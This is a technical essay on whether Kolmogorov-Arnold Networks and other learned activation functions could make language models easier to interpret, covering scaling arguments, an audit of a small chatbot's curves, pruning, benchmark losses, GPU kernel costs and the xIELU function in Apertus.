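The argument starts with a cubic spline fitted to a single curve, whose error shrinks like 1/G⁴ when the input range is divided into G intervals. In a KAN with a fixed number of units, every edge has its own spline and the number of parameters, N, grows in proportion to G, so the error of the whole network also shrinks like 1/N⁴. A method that divides up the whole input space at once suffers from the curse of dimensionality, because with d variables it needs about G^d cells. Its α is only 4/d. With 100 variables that is 0.04, and doubling the parameters would reduce the error by less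 than 3%.

The argument assumes that some network of smooth one-variable functions computes the target exactly. Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on five functions they had built to meet this condition, including one with 100 variables, and the KANs came close to α = 4. They call the assumption strong and leave open whether it holds for language modelling. On a set of textbook physics equations, KANs and ordinary networks did about equally well on average. Finer grids also need more data. With 1,000 training examples, the error on new examples began to rise again at around 50 grid intervals.

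The claim is about parameters, but developers pay for computing time. In the paper's test on images of handwritten digits, a KAN classified 98.2% correctly, compared with 97.9% for an ordinary network of the same shape, but took about 50 times as long to train. In the paper's spring 2024 abstract, Liu and colleagues claimed without qualification that KANs outperform ordinary networks in accuracy and interpretability. They limited this claim in a later version to "small-scale AI + Science tasks".

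### An ordinary network in disguise?

In a short review on the forum LessWrong, the user wecacuee called the paper by Liu and colleagues good but "more hype than substance". The reviewer objected that ordinary networks also have learnable activation functions, depending on what counts as the activation function, and that the paper hardly uses the theorem in its title. The reviewer also argued that a KAN is just an ordinary network with splines as activation functions. If so, KANs can't escape the curse of dimensionality unless ordinary networks do too.

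A little algebra supports the claim that a KAN is an ordinary network. On the coarse grid that Alves and Vicente used, every edge function is a mixture of six functions: silu and five bumps. All the edges that leave the same input share the same six. The layer can therefore apply the six functions to each input first and take weighted sums afterwards:

output = u₁·silu(x₁) + c₁₁·B₁(x₁) + … + c₁₅·B₅(x₁) + u₂·silu(x₂) + …

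With 384 inputs, this is a layer of 2,304 fixed functions followed by an ordinary weight matrix. Training adjusts only the weights, apart from an occasional shift of the grid. A plot of an edge function therefore shows six entries in that matrix and can't contain any information beyond the weights.

Liu and colleagues accept that one can rewrite a KAN as an ordinary network and vice versa. In *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Liu argues that this doesn't make them the same, any more than a person and a cup are the same because both consist of atoms. They may still differ in how well they train and how easily people can interpret them. This seems right for the exponential example, where the KAN's layout made the sine visible and an ordinary network would have hidden it. But it also means the readability of KANs depends on the task, so success with formulas doesn't show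 that they would be readable as language models.

The inventors of KANs kept developing them for science. In *KAN 2.0* (2024), Liu, Ma and colleagues added tools for finding relevant variables and modular structure in scientific data. Brice Ménard, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Quanta Magazine that KANs would probably work best where the equations have very few variables. *Understanding the Limitations of B-Spline KANs*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that B-spline KANs needed more computation and performed worse on real-world tasks. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still considered KANs unproven at the scale of large language models.

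### Measuring every curve in a chatbot

Alves and Vicente trained their KAN on 60,000 short conversations in which a chatbot plays a fish. The model has six layers, a width of 384 and about 10 million parameters. Each feed-forward layer connects 384 inputs directly to 384 outputs, so it has 147,456 edges.

They chose this size so that they could study every edge. In *KAN for Language Models*, Alves considers a full study infeasible at GPT-2's width of 768, where each layer would have four times as many edges. This seems too pessimistic for the automatic measurements. Twelve such layers have about 7 million curves, and a modern computer can easily evaluate each at 200 points, though a person could not look at them all.

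The main measurement compares each curve with the straight line that fits it best:

nonlinearity = (size of the difference between curve and line) / (size of the curve)

Size here means the root mean square over the sampled points. A straight line scores 0. Between −1 and 1, ReLU scores about 0.35 and the parabola x² about 0.67. The median edge in the chatbot scored 0.281, making it slightly straighter than a ReLU. Alves and Vicente counted edges that scored above 0.1 as nonlinear, which was 87.8% of them. Only 0.4% of the edges were inactive, with outputs close to zero everywhere.

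These figures are weak evidence of what the model learned. Alves and Vicente repeated the measurements on KANs they had trained on ordinary English text and found that 88.4% of the edges were nonlinear. The figure was 88.7% in an untrained network with random coefficients. A random mixture of bumps is rarely a straight line, so almost any KAN of this design would pass the test.

The score also depends on arbitrary constants in the edge functions. Adding 1 to one edge function and subtracting 1 from another that feeds the same output leaves their sum unchanged, so the network computes exactly what it did before. But x² + 1 scores only about 0.22, which makes the parabola look much straighter. The measure of activity has the same weakness, because an edge that always outputs 5 counts as highly active even though it carries no information about its input. Subtracting each curve's average before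 computing either measure would solve both problems.

Alves and Vicente then took the 50 most active edges in each layer and tried to fit each with one of six simple formulas: a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic, two S-shaped functions and x·silu(x). In 93.3% of cases, the best formula accounted for more than 99% of the curve's variation. The same test on untrained networks gave about 63%, so training did make a difference here, by smoothing the most active curves.

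The fits covered 300 edges, or 0.03% of the total. Most were cubics, which have four coefficients, so each formula replaced six learned numbers with four. This makes the description slightly shorter, but nobody thinks that cubics generated the fish conversations. Finding the sine in the exponential example was more of a discovery because the formula there was the rule that had generated the data.

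### Flexible curves and readable ones

To find out whether the simple shapes came from training or from the coarse grid, Alves and Vicente trained the same model with finer grids and gave it more training steps where needed. They repeated the formula test each time:

| Grid intervals | Learned numbers per edge | Active curves that fit a simple formula | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 97% | 0.288 |
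| 5 | 9 | 18.7% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 14 | 13.3% | 0.371 |
| 20 | 24 | 1% | 3.02 |

The 97% figure comes from this series of models, and the 93.3% figure from the main audit of the same design. Adding three numbers per edge made most of the formulas fail. Alves and Vicente conclude that the curves are simple because the grid is coarse, and that claims about readable KANs should apply only to KANs with few bumps per edge.

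The short list of formulas may exaggerate the drop. It had no sine and no single bump, so a curve with either shape would count as a failure even though a person could describe it in a word. Another measurement doesn't depend on the list. On the coarse grid, mixtures of four basic shapes accounted for 99.9% of the variation among the curves in a layer. The share had to be high, because six numbers allow at most six basic shapes. It fell to 91% with five intervals and 75% with ten, so the finer curves really were more varied.

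In this experiment, the model with the coarsest grid had readable curves and also the lowest loss, so a developer would not have had to choose between the two. Alves and Vicente describe the first three losses as comparable, but the loss with ten intervals was 29% higher than with the coarsest grid. The model with 20 intervals never trained properly. Liu and colleagues had met the same problem on small tasks, where networks that started with a fine grid easily got stuck. They avoided this by training on a coarse grid first and then refining it. Alves and Vicente appear to have trained each grid size from the beginning, so models with finer grids may be able to reach lower losses than they reported.

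The result is still awkward for KANs because the scaling argument predicts that a KAN with a fixed number of units becomes more accurate when its grids are divided more finely, the same change that made the chatbot's curves hard to summarise. When a KAN is learning a formula, accuracy and readability don't conflict. If the correct curve is a sine, a finer grid brings the learned curve closer to a sine, which makes it easier to recognise. A language model has no known set of correct curves, and training can use the finer grid to add whatever bumps and wiggles reduce the loss.

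### How much one can prune

Pruning made the exponential example readable by cutting its 15 edges to three. Alves and Vicente pruned the chatbot by setting the least active edge functions to zero. They compared this with deleting neurons from a standard GELU model they had trained on the same conversations. The table gives the validation loss after pruning.

| Share removed | KAN, least active edges | KAN, random edges | GELU model, least active neurons | GELU model, random neurons |
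|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 10% | 0.282 | 0.294 | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| 20% | 0.285 | 0.335 | 0.276 | 0.274 |
| 30% | 0.290 | 0.480 | 0.283 | 0.281 |
| 40% | 0.302 | 0.873 | 0.299 | 0.313 |
| 50% | 0.355 | 1.873 | 0.358 | 0.506 |

Removing 20 to 25% of the KAN's edges causes an increase of less than 0.005. The standard model tolerated a similar amount of pruning, so this isn't an advantage of KANs. The standard model's neurons were so redundant that deleting up to 30% of them at random did no more harm than deleting the least active ones.

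In the KAN's favor, the activity of an edge helps show whether the model needs it, since random deletion damaged the model badly while deletion by activity hardly hurt it. Alves and Vicente computed this activity from the curves alone, without running text through the model. For the standard model, they had to record the neurons' activity on data, because ranking neurons by the size of their weights worked much worse beyond 20% deletion.

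But pruning a quarter of the edges still leaves about 660,000, and pruning half raises the loss by 25%. In the exponential example, pruning 80% of the edges improved accuracy because the correct answer needed only three edges. Nothing suggests that a conversational model, even one that only talks about life as a fish, could work with a few dozen edges.

Alves and Vicente pruned a finished model, whereas Liu and colleagues use penalties during training to push the functions on unimportant edges toward zero before pruning. Training a language model with such penalties might allow much more pruning. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, developed this idea on small scientific tasks. They point out that larger KANs become hard to interpret, so they let training switch off individual edges and choose how many layers to keep. Switching off edges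 was not enough by itself, but combining it with the choice of depth gave much smaller networks that were at least as accurate as the alternatives. The method works because training can drop later layers that add nothing, so it seems less likely to help a language model that needs all its layers.

### The quality of the models

On the fish conversations, the KAN had a loss of 0.2883, compared with 0.2770 for the GELU model and 0.2763 for SwiGLU. The KAN had about 15% fewer parameters, but Alves and Vicente don't think this explains the whole gap. All the KAN variants they tested were also slower.

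For a more reliable comparison, they used BabyLM, a public benchmark with about 10 million words of training text, largely speech to children and transcripts of conversation. They trained four designs of about 13.8 million parameters ten times each. The average losses were 3.770 for SwiGLU, 3.781 for learned polynomials, 3.800 for learned rational functions and 3.820 for GELU. With ten runs per design, these differences can't be due to chance.

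At this size, the learned functions made no large or consistent difference to what the models could do. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair. All four designs scored between 62.4% and 63.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The rational design was best by a small margin, but the GELU model came first on a supplementary set of sentence pairs. On a test of basic world knowledge, every model scored at the level of guessing.

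That is not encouraging, because neither of the two learned designs is the readable kind, which has a curve on each edge. They keep the standard weight matrices and share a few learned curves among large groups of units. Both designs are therefore learned activation functions with coarse granularity. The rational design comes from the Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer, a model for images, and Alves reports that a set of eight such curves has 38 learned numbers in total. The spline KAN that Alves and Vicente had audited did clearly worse, with a loss about 0.25 higher than the four main designs and a BLiMP score of about 59%.

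The first of two larger tests used a model with 124 million parameters, the size of GPT-2, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model's design, MLPEdge, still has a separate function on every edge but builds it from a tiny neural network instead of a spline. It reached a perplexity of 20.96, compared with 16.58 for a standard model of the same size. That is 26% higher, close to the difference of about 28% that corresponds to the 0.25 gap in loss on BabyLM.

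The second test used the rational design at 286 million parameters and measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would use to encode each byte of text (lower is better). The standard SwiGLU model scored 0.8464. The rational model scored 0.8904 with four groups of units and 0.9030 with eight, so more separate curves made it worse.

| Test | Parameters | Standard model | Learned functions | A curve on each edge? |
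|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish conversations, loss | 10–12 million | 0.2770 | 0.2883 | yes |
| BabyLM, loss | 13.8 million | 3.820 | 3.800 | no |
| Wikipedia, perplexity | 124 million | 16.58 | 20.96 | yes |
| Web text, bits per byte | 286 million | 0.8464 | 0.8904 | no |

The standard model uses GELU in the first three rows and SwiGLU in the last. On BabyLM, SwiGLU would have beaten the learned functions too.

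Alves and Vicente are cautious about the two larger tests because each figure comes from a single run, and the 286-million-parameter models trained for only 2,520 steps, on about 1.3 billion tokens. When they continued the four-group model to 5,040 steps with gentler settings, it improved to 0.8616, still worse than the standard model at 2,520 steps. They didn't continue the standard model, so nobody knows whether the gap was closing. They ask for at least 10,000 steps with both designs, several runs of each and some sizes in between before anyone draws conclusions about scaling. They say their results don't rule out KANs becoming competitive.

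Even with these reservations, these results are discouraging for the safety proposal. The designs that performed about as well as standard models on BabyLM used a handful of shared curves. Both designs with a curve on each edge had perplexity about a quarter worse than standard models, and a frontier developer would be very unlikely to accept a gap that large.

### What an edge connects

Suppose a developer accepted it anyway, and an auditor found that one edge in the fourth layer follows the formula 0.3x³ − x almost perfectly. The edge runs from the 217th coordinate of the token's vector to the 40th coordinate of the layer's output. The auditor would know how one number affects the other, but not what either number represents. This problem didn't arise for the inputs in the knot, exponential and MONK-2 examples, because they had names before training began.

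The problem goes beyond missing names, because a feature may be spread over several coordinates. Suppose feature A raises two coordinates equally, and feature B raises the first and lowers the second. If the features have strengths a and b, the coordinates are a + b and a − b. Suppose the edges from these coordinates to one output are x² and −x². The output is then

(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

The layer's output is zero unless features A and B are both present. If A means that the user has asked for a password and B means that nobody is monitoring the conversation, an auditor would want to know that the layer detects the combination. But the plots show only two parabolas, one opening upwards and the other downwards, and each responds to A alone and to B alone. To see that these separate responses cancel, the auditor has to add the two curves and know which directions stand for A and B.

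KANs do compute products this way. When Liu and colleagues trained one to multiply x by y, it used the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). They could recognise the identity because they knew what x and y were and had only a few curves to combine. In the chatbot, every output is the sum of 384 curves. An auditor could look for the directions of A and B with a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool, but these tools also work on standard models, so the auditor would still have to do the post-hoc work despite the expense of the KAN.

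The coordinates of a token's vector might be easier to interpret in a KAN than in a standard transformer. In a standard transformer, a weight matrix mixes the coordinates before the activation function is applied, so the feed-forward layer treats no coordinate as special. In a KAN, the edge functions act on the coordinates directly. Elhage and colleagues' argument about activation functions and symmetry implies that this gives training some tendency to align features with single coordinates. If that happened, the 217th coordinate might have a recognisable meaning, and the curves that start from it would be worth reading. But a model with more features than coordinates would still benefit from storing them in superposition. The audit can't settle this, since it measured the shapes of the curves and not what the coordinates respond to.

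Barez and colleagues argue that features, whether researchers extract them afterwards or build them in, are units of analysis, and that an explanation also has to show how these units interact. For KANs, that work has barely begun. One of the next steps Alves lists is a search for the edges that determine whether the chatbot talks like a fish or gives a generic reply. Researchers can delete an edge from a KAN exactly, so it would be straightforward to remove groups of edges and see which replies change. This would test whether edges have identifiable roles, which no measurement of their shape can show.

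## Running learned functions on GPUs

A rational activation function adds almost no arithmetic to a large model. In the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, each of a neuron's 16,384 weights takes one multiplication and one addition per token, or 32,768 operations per neuron. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer*, count 21 operations for a rational function with ten coefficients, which would add 0.06% to that total. But Raffel and Chen (2025), in *FlashKAT*, found that image models with these functions trained 102 to 123 times more slowly than ordinary models of the same size.

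Researchers traced most of the slowdown to a single step in the code and fixed it. An estimate of what learned functions would cost a frontier developer has to separate coding faults like this from costs that no code can avoid.

### Memory traffic

A GPU has thousands of small processors, which calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from its main memory. Raffel and Chen cite measurements for Nvidia's A100 GPU, where a fetch from main memory takes about 466 clock cycles, compared with 29 for the small shared memory beside the processors. GPUs are therefore fastest at tasks that need a lot of arithmetic for each number fetched.

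Matrix multiplication keeps a GPU's processors busy because it performs many operations for each number it reads or writes. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes 2 billion operations but involves only 3 million numbers, or about 670 operations per number. An activation function reads one number and writes one back. Even if it performs 21 operations in between, that is only about ten per number, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. To check this, Raffel and Chen made a GPU repeat the arithmetic of a rational function eight times. The forward pass, which computes the function's output, still took 4.9 milliseconds.

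Inefficient code makes a GPU spend more time waiting for memory. In a standard library like PyTorch, a programmer can write a polynomial as a series of steps, such as squaring x, multiplying by a coefficient and adding the result to a total. Unless something combines these steps, each one launches its own GPU program, or kernel, which reads the whole array from main memory and writes the result back. Each launch also adds a short delay. A fused kernel performs all the steps in one pass. Standard functions such as GELU come with fused kernels, but somebody has to write one for a new function. With the kernel that Yang and Wang wrote for rational functions, an A5000 GPU processed 2,313 batches per second, 12% fewer than with GELU.

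### Adding up the gradients

That test seems to have covered only the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes each parameter's gradient, meaning how much a small change in the parameter would change the loss. Every use of a shared curve contributes to the gradients of its coefficients. For the coefficient aᵢ in the numerator of a rational function, the contribution from one input x is

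g·xⁱ/Q(x)

where g is the effect of the function's output on the loss and Q(x) is the denominator. Each contribution is easy to compute, but the GPU has to add up an enormous number of them. Raffel and Chen's test used 1,024 images, each with 197 tokens of 768 numbers, or 155 million inputs in all. Each input affects ten coefficients, and the layer had eight curves, so about 1.5 billion contributions went into 80 totals.

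In the original code, each thread (one of the GPU's many parallel strands of work) added its contributions directly to the totals in main memory. Two threads can't safely update the same total at once, so they had to take turns reading it, adding a number and writing it back. The backward pass took 1.03 seconds on an RTX 4060 Ti, about 200 times as long as the forward pass. The slow backward pass may also explain why RAFT, the BERT-size model with rational functions, was slower than its GELU counterpart in training but faster in use.

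In FlashKAT, a block of threads first adds up its gradient contributions in nearby memory, then updates the main totals once. For example, if a block covers 16 tokens and the 96 positions that share a curve, one update replaces 1,536. With this method, the backward pass took 7.3 milliseconds, 140 times faster than before. The gradients also became about 100 times more accurate, because the method avoids adding many tiny numbers one by one to a large total, which loses digits.

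Raffel and Chen then measured the training speed of complete models on an H200 GPU, in images per second:

| Parameters | Ordinary model | Rational functions, original code | Rational functions, FlashKAT | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 million | 8,955 | 88 | 6,318 | 29% |
| 22.1 million | 5,312 | 43 | 3,742 | 30% |
| 86.6 million | 2,457 | 21 | 1,802 | 27% |

The paper describes the remaining gap as about 25%, slightly less than its figures imply. A better version of the same kernel couldn't close much of it, because the backward pass already uses 92% of the GPU's memory bandwidth. To close more of it, a programmer would have to merge the function with the neighbouring matrix multiplication, so that intermediate values don't go through main memory.

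The gap should also shrink in wider models, because the work of multiplying matrices grows with the square of the width, while applying an activation function grows only in proportion to it. In the table, however, the gap barely changes even though the width quadruples from the first row to the last. Perhaps the matrices in the smallest model are too small to use an H200 fully. Apertus is more than ten times as wide as the largest of these models, and its learned function slows it only slightly, but that function is also much simpler.

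### Speed in language models

Alves and Vicente found similar problems in language models. One of their designs uses Chebyshev polynomials, each computed from the previous two. The feed-forward layer keeps its two weight matrices and needs less than 1% more arithmetic than a GELU layer, but it took 9.2 times as long to run on an Apple M4 Pro chip. The matrix multiplications took 2.0 milliseconds, about as long as the entire GELU layer, and the learned functions took 18.4 milliseconds.

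PyTorch's compiler, which fuses steps automatically, halved the time of the Chebyshev layer, but the layer was still 4.6 times slower than the GELU layer. Alves and Vicente conclude that closing the gap would require a hand-written kernel. They also repeated the test without the compiler on an Nvidia RTX A6000, where the Chebyshev layer was 5.5 times slower than the GELU layer and a layer with rational functions was 4.5 times slower.

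These figures are for the forward pass of a single feed-forward layer. The slowdown of a complete model is smaller, because attention and the other parts take the same time in both designs. The following times are for the fish chatbot on the Apple chip:

| Feed-forward layer | Training run (seconds) | Generating a reply (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 562 | 309 |
| SwiGLU | 600 | 321 |
| Rational, shared curves | 826 | 381 |
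| Chebyshev, shared curves | 1,246 | 550 |
| Spline on each edge | 1,085 | 613 |
| Tiny neural network on each edge | 764 | 536 |

The H100 measurement is more relevant to frontier developers, who don't train on Apple laptops. The SwiGLU model, with 286 million parameters, processed about 508,000 tokens per second in training and the rational model about 290,000, so the rational model took 1.75 times as long per token. It also had a worse loss after the same number of steps, so its total disadvantage is larger than the slowdown alone.

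Part of the reason may be that this design, from Yang and Wang, applies a rational function before each of the two matrices in a layer. A standard layer applies its activation function only once, between the matrices, so the rational design needs an extra pass through memory. If the extra function doesn't help with interpretability, a developer could leave it out.

The slowdown would have been much worse without special code. In slides about the project, Alves reports that an early version took 10 seconds per training step and used only 5.6% of the GPU's peak arithmetic speed. A fused kernel for the backward pass cut the time to 2.87 seconds and raised the share to 19.4%. Most of the original ten seconds probably went into the work the kernels did, such as adding up gradients in the slow way that Raffel and Chen discovered. Alves also highlights the roughly 480 kernel launches in each step,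 but a launch usually takes a few microseconds, so together they would add only a few milliseconds.

### One curve for each neuron

All the rational models above share each curve among many units. A safety researcher would prefer a separate curve for each neuron, so it matters whether separate curves would run even slower.

Yang and Wang's experiment with separate parameters for each channel is probably a poor guide to how long a model with a curve for each neuron would take to train. Their smallest image model, with eight curves in each set, took 12 hours to train and classified 74.6% of images correctly. Giving each channel its own parameters raised the accuracy to 74.8% and the training time to 38 hours. But it also raised the amount of arithmetic by 56%, which separate curves shouldn't do, because a GPU evaluates the function once per channel whether or not the channels share coefficients.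 The slower version probably did extra computation, such as evaluating a separate function for each edge.

(The 12 hours are also hard to reconcile with Raffel and Chen's measurements. At 88 images per second, the same training run would need about a hundred H200s to finish in that time. The two teams may have timed different versions of the code.)

One can get a better estimate from Raffel and Chen's formula for memory traffic in the backward pass. For a rational function with ten coefficients, FlashKAT reads or writes main memory this many times per input:

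3·(1 + 10/(S·d))

S is the number of tokens in a block, and d is the number of units that share a curve. The 1 represents the unavoidable traffic from reading the input and its incoming gradient and writing the outgoing gradient. The fraction represents the traffic for the coefficients and their totals. With 16 tokens per block and 96 units per curve, the fraction adds 0.7%. If every neuron has its own curve, d is 1 and the fraction adds 63% at the same block size. Increasing the block size to 1,000 tokens reduces that to 1%, and a language model's training step has more than enough tokens for blocks this large (524,288 in Alves and Vicente's largest runs).

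Ordinary networks with biases already add up gradients this way, because the gradient for each bias is a sum over all the tokens. So with a suitable kernel, training a curve for each neuron should be about as fast as training one for each group. Separate curves shouldn't slow the finished model much either, because the GPU would load only ten coefficients for each neuron alongside its 16,384 weights. However, Raffel and Chen didn't time such a model, and this estimate leaves out practical difficulties such as fitting large blocks into the GPU's shared memory.

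The hardware is therefore probably not the main reason developers share curves. Yang and Wang found that accuracy rose from 74.2% with two curve-sharing groups to 74.6% with eight, then stopped improving. In a larger model, the trained curves within a layer resembled each other, and most were close to the straight line y = x, partly because half of the functions had started as that line. Still, a developer who cares only about accuracy has little reason to give neurons separate curves, and anyone who wants them for safety would probably have to pay for the kernel.

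Yang and Wang also found a possible way to avoid some of the training slowdown. They copied the weights of a trained standard model into a rational one, set the first function in each layer to y = x and the second to imitate the original activation function, and then continued training. Their 22-million-parameter model reached 82.0% this way, compared with 81.2% when trained from random weights. Fang and colleagues had found that a late change of activation function made BERT worse, but starting from a close copy of the old function may prevent this. If this method also worked for large language models, a developer could do most of the training at full speed and add learned functions near the end.

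### A curve on each edge

Better kernels can fix the slow evaluation of splines, but they can't remove all the overhead of putting a function on each edge. The usual method builds each spline from simpler ones, which takes 204 operations by Yang and Wang's count, whereas an ordinary weight needs two. But a layer can compute the basis functions once per input and leave the rest to a matrix multiplication. By Alves and Vicente's estimate, the coarse spline layers in their chatbot need about a quarter less arithmetic than the GELU layers, which have four times as many neurons as inputs. The spline model still took twice as long to generate a reply, so most of its slowdown came from the way the code ran on the chip.

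MLPEdge puts a tiny neural network on each edge. It computes eight simple functions of each input and multiplies the results by one large matrix. A GPT-2-sized model using MLPEdge processed 48,921 tokens per second in training on an RTX A6000, 11% fewer than the standard model. This slowdown was smaller than that of any of the rational models above, even though every edge had its own curve.

Learned functions need more parameters, and neither a faster kernel nor a faster GPU would change that. An edge in MLPEdge needs eight parameters instead of one, so Alves and Vicente had to drop the expansion step to match the size of the standard model, which predicted text much better.

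In *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Pozdnyakov and Schwaller (2025) accept the extra parameters but reduce the arithmetic. If a curve has 20 straight pieces, the GPU can work out which piece applies to a given x, look up its slope and height in a table, and do one multiplication and one addition. This takes the same arithmetic with 20 pieces or 2,000. Their functions each take two inputs, so each one is a surface over a grid, and its value at a point is a weighted average of the four nearest grid values. A layer of these functions needs twice the arithmetic of an ordinary weight matrix of the same shape.

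On an H100, the lookup layer took about eight times as long as the weight matrix with up to 20 intervals per input, and 9.5 times as long with up to 40. Pozdnyakov and Schwaller attribute the difference mainly to scattered memory access, and point out that programmers have spent decades optimising matrix multiplication. They prefer to compare the lookup layer with an ordinary layer that has the same number of parameters. With 20 intervals, the lookup layer has about 220 times as many parameters as a weight matrix of the same shape, so by this standard it is 27.5 times faster.

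That comparison is useful if the extra parameters let a developer build a smaller network. On a dataset of distorted methane molecules, lookup networks matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with more than ten times the throughput. Convolutional lookup networks needed 1.7 times less arithmetic than ordinary ones to reach the same accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection. But these tests didn't include language models. Pozdnyakov and Schwaller also timed their kernels with 32-bit numbers, but developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers, which GPUs multiply much faster. Replacing the 56 billion feed-forward weights of Apertus with tables of this size would take about 12 trillion numbers. The method also makes interpretability worse, because a surface with 441 grid values is harder to read than a curve.

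*MetaCluster* (Raffel, Renjith and Chen, 2026) reduces the storage these curves need. It first trains a small extra network to generate each edge's coefficients from one or two numbers, which forces the curves to resemble each other. It then groups the curves in each layer into 16 clusters and replaces each curve with the average of its cluster. Finally, it discards the extra network and briefly trains the 16 average curves. Each edge then stores only a four-bit number identifying its curve, which takes less space than an ordinary weight.

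On CIFAR-10, this shrank a KAN from 3,065 to 38 kilobytes, while its accuracy fell from 47.5% to 46.0%. One of the convolutional networks lost more accuracy, falling from 76.3% to 69.1%. The compressed KAN was no faster than the original on an RTX 5090, and the paper's timing tests don't include an ordinary network. The compression also doesn't help during training, when the extra network still has to generate full coefficients for every edge.

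Clustering the curves would help an auditor, who could examine all 16 in a layer in a minute. But the model would still need one entry per edge recording which curve applies, and in a large model those billions of entries would hold most of the information. The auditor would still have to interpret a table much like a weight matrix, with 16 possible values for each entry.

### Many GPUs

Frontier models train on thousands of GPUs, which constantly exchange gradients. In *Scalability Analysis of Distributed Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Training on High-Performance Computing Systems*, Chen, García-Selfa and Quesada Barriuso (2026) trained a spline KAN by giving each GPU a copy of the model and its own share of the data. Eight A100s trained it 5.97 times as fast as one, which is 75% of the ideal speed-up. The GPUs spent between 1.3% and 6.1% of their time exchanging gradients, depending on how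 they were distributed among machines.

Chen and colleagues conclude that KANs scale much like other networks, but they didn't train an ordinary network for comparison. Their largest model had 21,542 parameters and learned the function x² + y². They used the slow standard method of evaluating splines, which makes the time spent exchanging gradients look small next to the calculations. They point out that faster spline code would shorten the calculations, so the exchange would take up a larger share of the total time.

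In a large model, the number of parameters would again matter most, because GPUs that hold copies of the same weights have to exchange a gradient for every parameter. If each edge has six parameters, the GPUs exchange six times as much gradient data as they would for ordinary weights between the same units. Ten coefficients per neuron would add less than 0.1% to the gradient data for a feed-forward layer in Apertus. When developers split a large layer across several GPUs, each GPU could store the learned functions of its own neurons along with their weights.

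## Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model with two learned numbers per layer

A curve with only two learned numbers avoids most of these hardware problems. Each layer of the Apertus models, including the 70-billion-parameter one discussed above, has one such curve, called xIELU. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released them in September 2025. They chose xIELU to make training more efficient. They also published their tests, weights and engineering problems, so Apertus is good evidence of the drawbacks of using a learned function in a large model.

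### A curve designed from its slope

Allen Hao Huang and Imanol Schlag, who both later worked on Apertus, introduced xIELU in *Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration*. They first decided what slope the curve should have at each input, because the slope controls how strongly the training signal passes back through a neuron. They wanted it to have two properties. For positive inputs it should keep growing, as it does in ReLU², a function that squares positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. For some negative inputs it should be negative, as in GELU and Swish. They believe this explains why those two functions beat ReLU, though they say a full explanation would need more theory. The slope they chose is

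slope(z) = 2αₚz + 0.5 if z > 0, and slope(z) = αₙ(eᶻ − 1) + 0.5 if z ≤ 0

Training sets αₚ, which applies to positive inputs, and αₙ, which applies to negative ones. Both halves have a slope of 0.5 at zero, the same as GELU, so they join smoothly. Integrating each half, and making the curve pass through the origin, gives the activation function:

xIELU(z) = αₚz² + 0.5z if z > 0, and xIELU(z) = αₙ(eᶻ − 1 − z) + 0.5z if z ≤ 0

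Both numbers start at 0.8. With those values, an input of 2 gives 4.2, an input of −1 gives about −0.21 and an input of −4 gives about 0.41. The last output is positive because the curve is lowest at an input near −1 and rises as inputs become more negative.

Training can move this turning point but can't remove it. Far to the left the slope approaches 0.5 − αₙ, and the code keeps αₙ above 0.5, so the curve always eventually rises as the input becomes more negative. Every layer therefore has a lopsided U whatever it learns, and only the proportions of the U can reflect what training did.

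### The first tests

Huang and Schlag trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on about 125 billion tokens. They widened the ungated layers so that the gated and ungated models matched in size and computation. They also tested xIPReLU, a variant of xIELU that needs less computation and follows a parabola on each side of zero.

| Function | Learned numbers per layer | Final loss | Milliseconds per training step |
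|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 0 | 2.353 | 549 |
| ReLU² | 0 | 2.337 | 534 |
| xIPReLU | 2 | 2.327 | 542 |
| xIELU | 2 | 2.323 | 560 |

xIELU was 2% slower than SwiGLU, but this was before anyone had written a fused kernel for it. It was behind SwiGLU early in training, caught up after 20 billion tokens and then pulled further ahead. The better loss probably more than repaid the 2%.

ReLU², which has no learned numbers, accounted for just over half of the improvement over SwiGLU. It's unclear how much of the rest came from learning the two numbers, because none of the variants in the paper fixed both at well-chosen values. Some of Huang and Schlag's shorter runs suggest that learning helps. Replacing the left half of xIELU with Swish raised perplexity from 17.52 to 18.18, while replacing it with a version of Swish that has a learned number raised it only to 17.84. But a good fixed value might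 have worked just as well, as it did for IGLU.

The advantage was also smaller in a larger model. With 3 billion parameters, xIELU had a loss of 2.258 and SwiGLU had 2.273, a gap half the size of the earlier one. On ten benchmarks, the xIELU model averaged 39.7 and the SwiGLU model 39.6. The xIELU model did better on factual questions but worse on several tests of common sense.

### From 1.5 billion parameters to 70 billion

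Before the main run, Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested their planned changes one at a time on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 100 billion tokens:

| Change to the standard model | Final training loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.037 |
| Attention can't cross from one document to another | 2.037 |
| New learning-rate schedule | 2.033 |
| AdEMAMix optimiser in place of AdamW | 2.002 |
| xIELU in place of SwiGLU, with wider layers | 1.997 |

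xIELU gave the largest improvement, slightly ahead of the new optimiser, which is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. This is a clean comparison of two kinds of layer. It doesn't isolate the learned numbers, because the change also removed the gate.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured the 30–40% saving in training tokens on a 3-billion-parameter test model, which combined all the successful changes with a modified attention layer and a training objective that discourages memorisation. The loss fell from 1.906 to 1.843. They also retrained OLMo 2, another open model, on its original data with their recipe, which reached the same loss with 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 30% fewer at 7 billion. These savings come from the whole recipe, and nobody has published the saving from xIELU alone. Judging by the tests of individual changes, xIELU and the optimiser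 probably account for most of the savings, in roughly equal parts.

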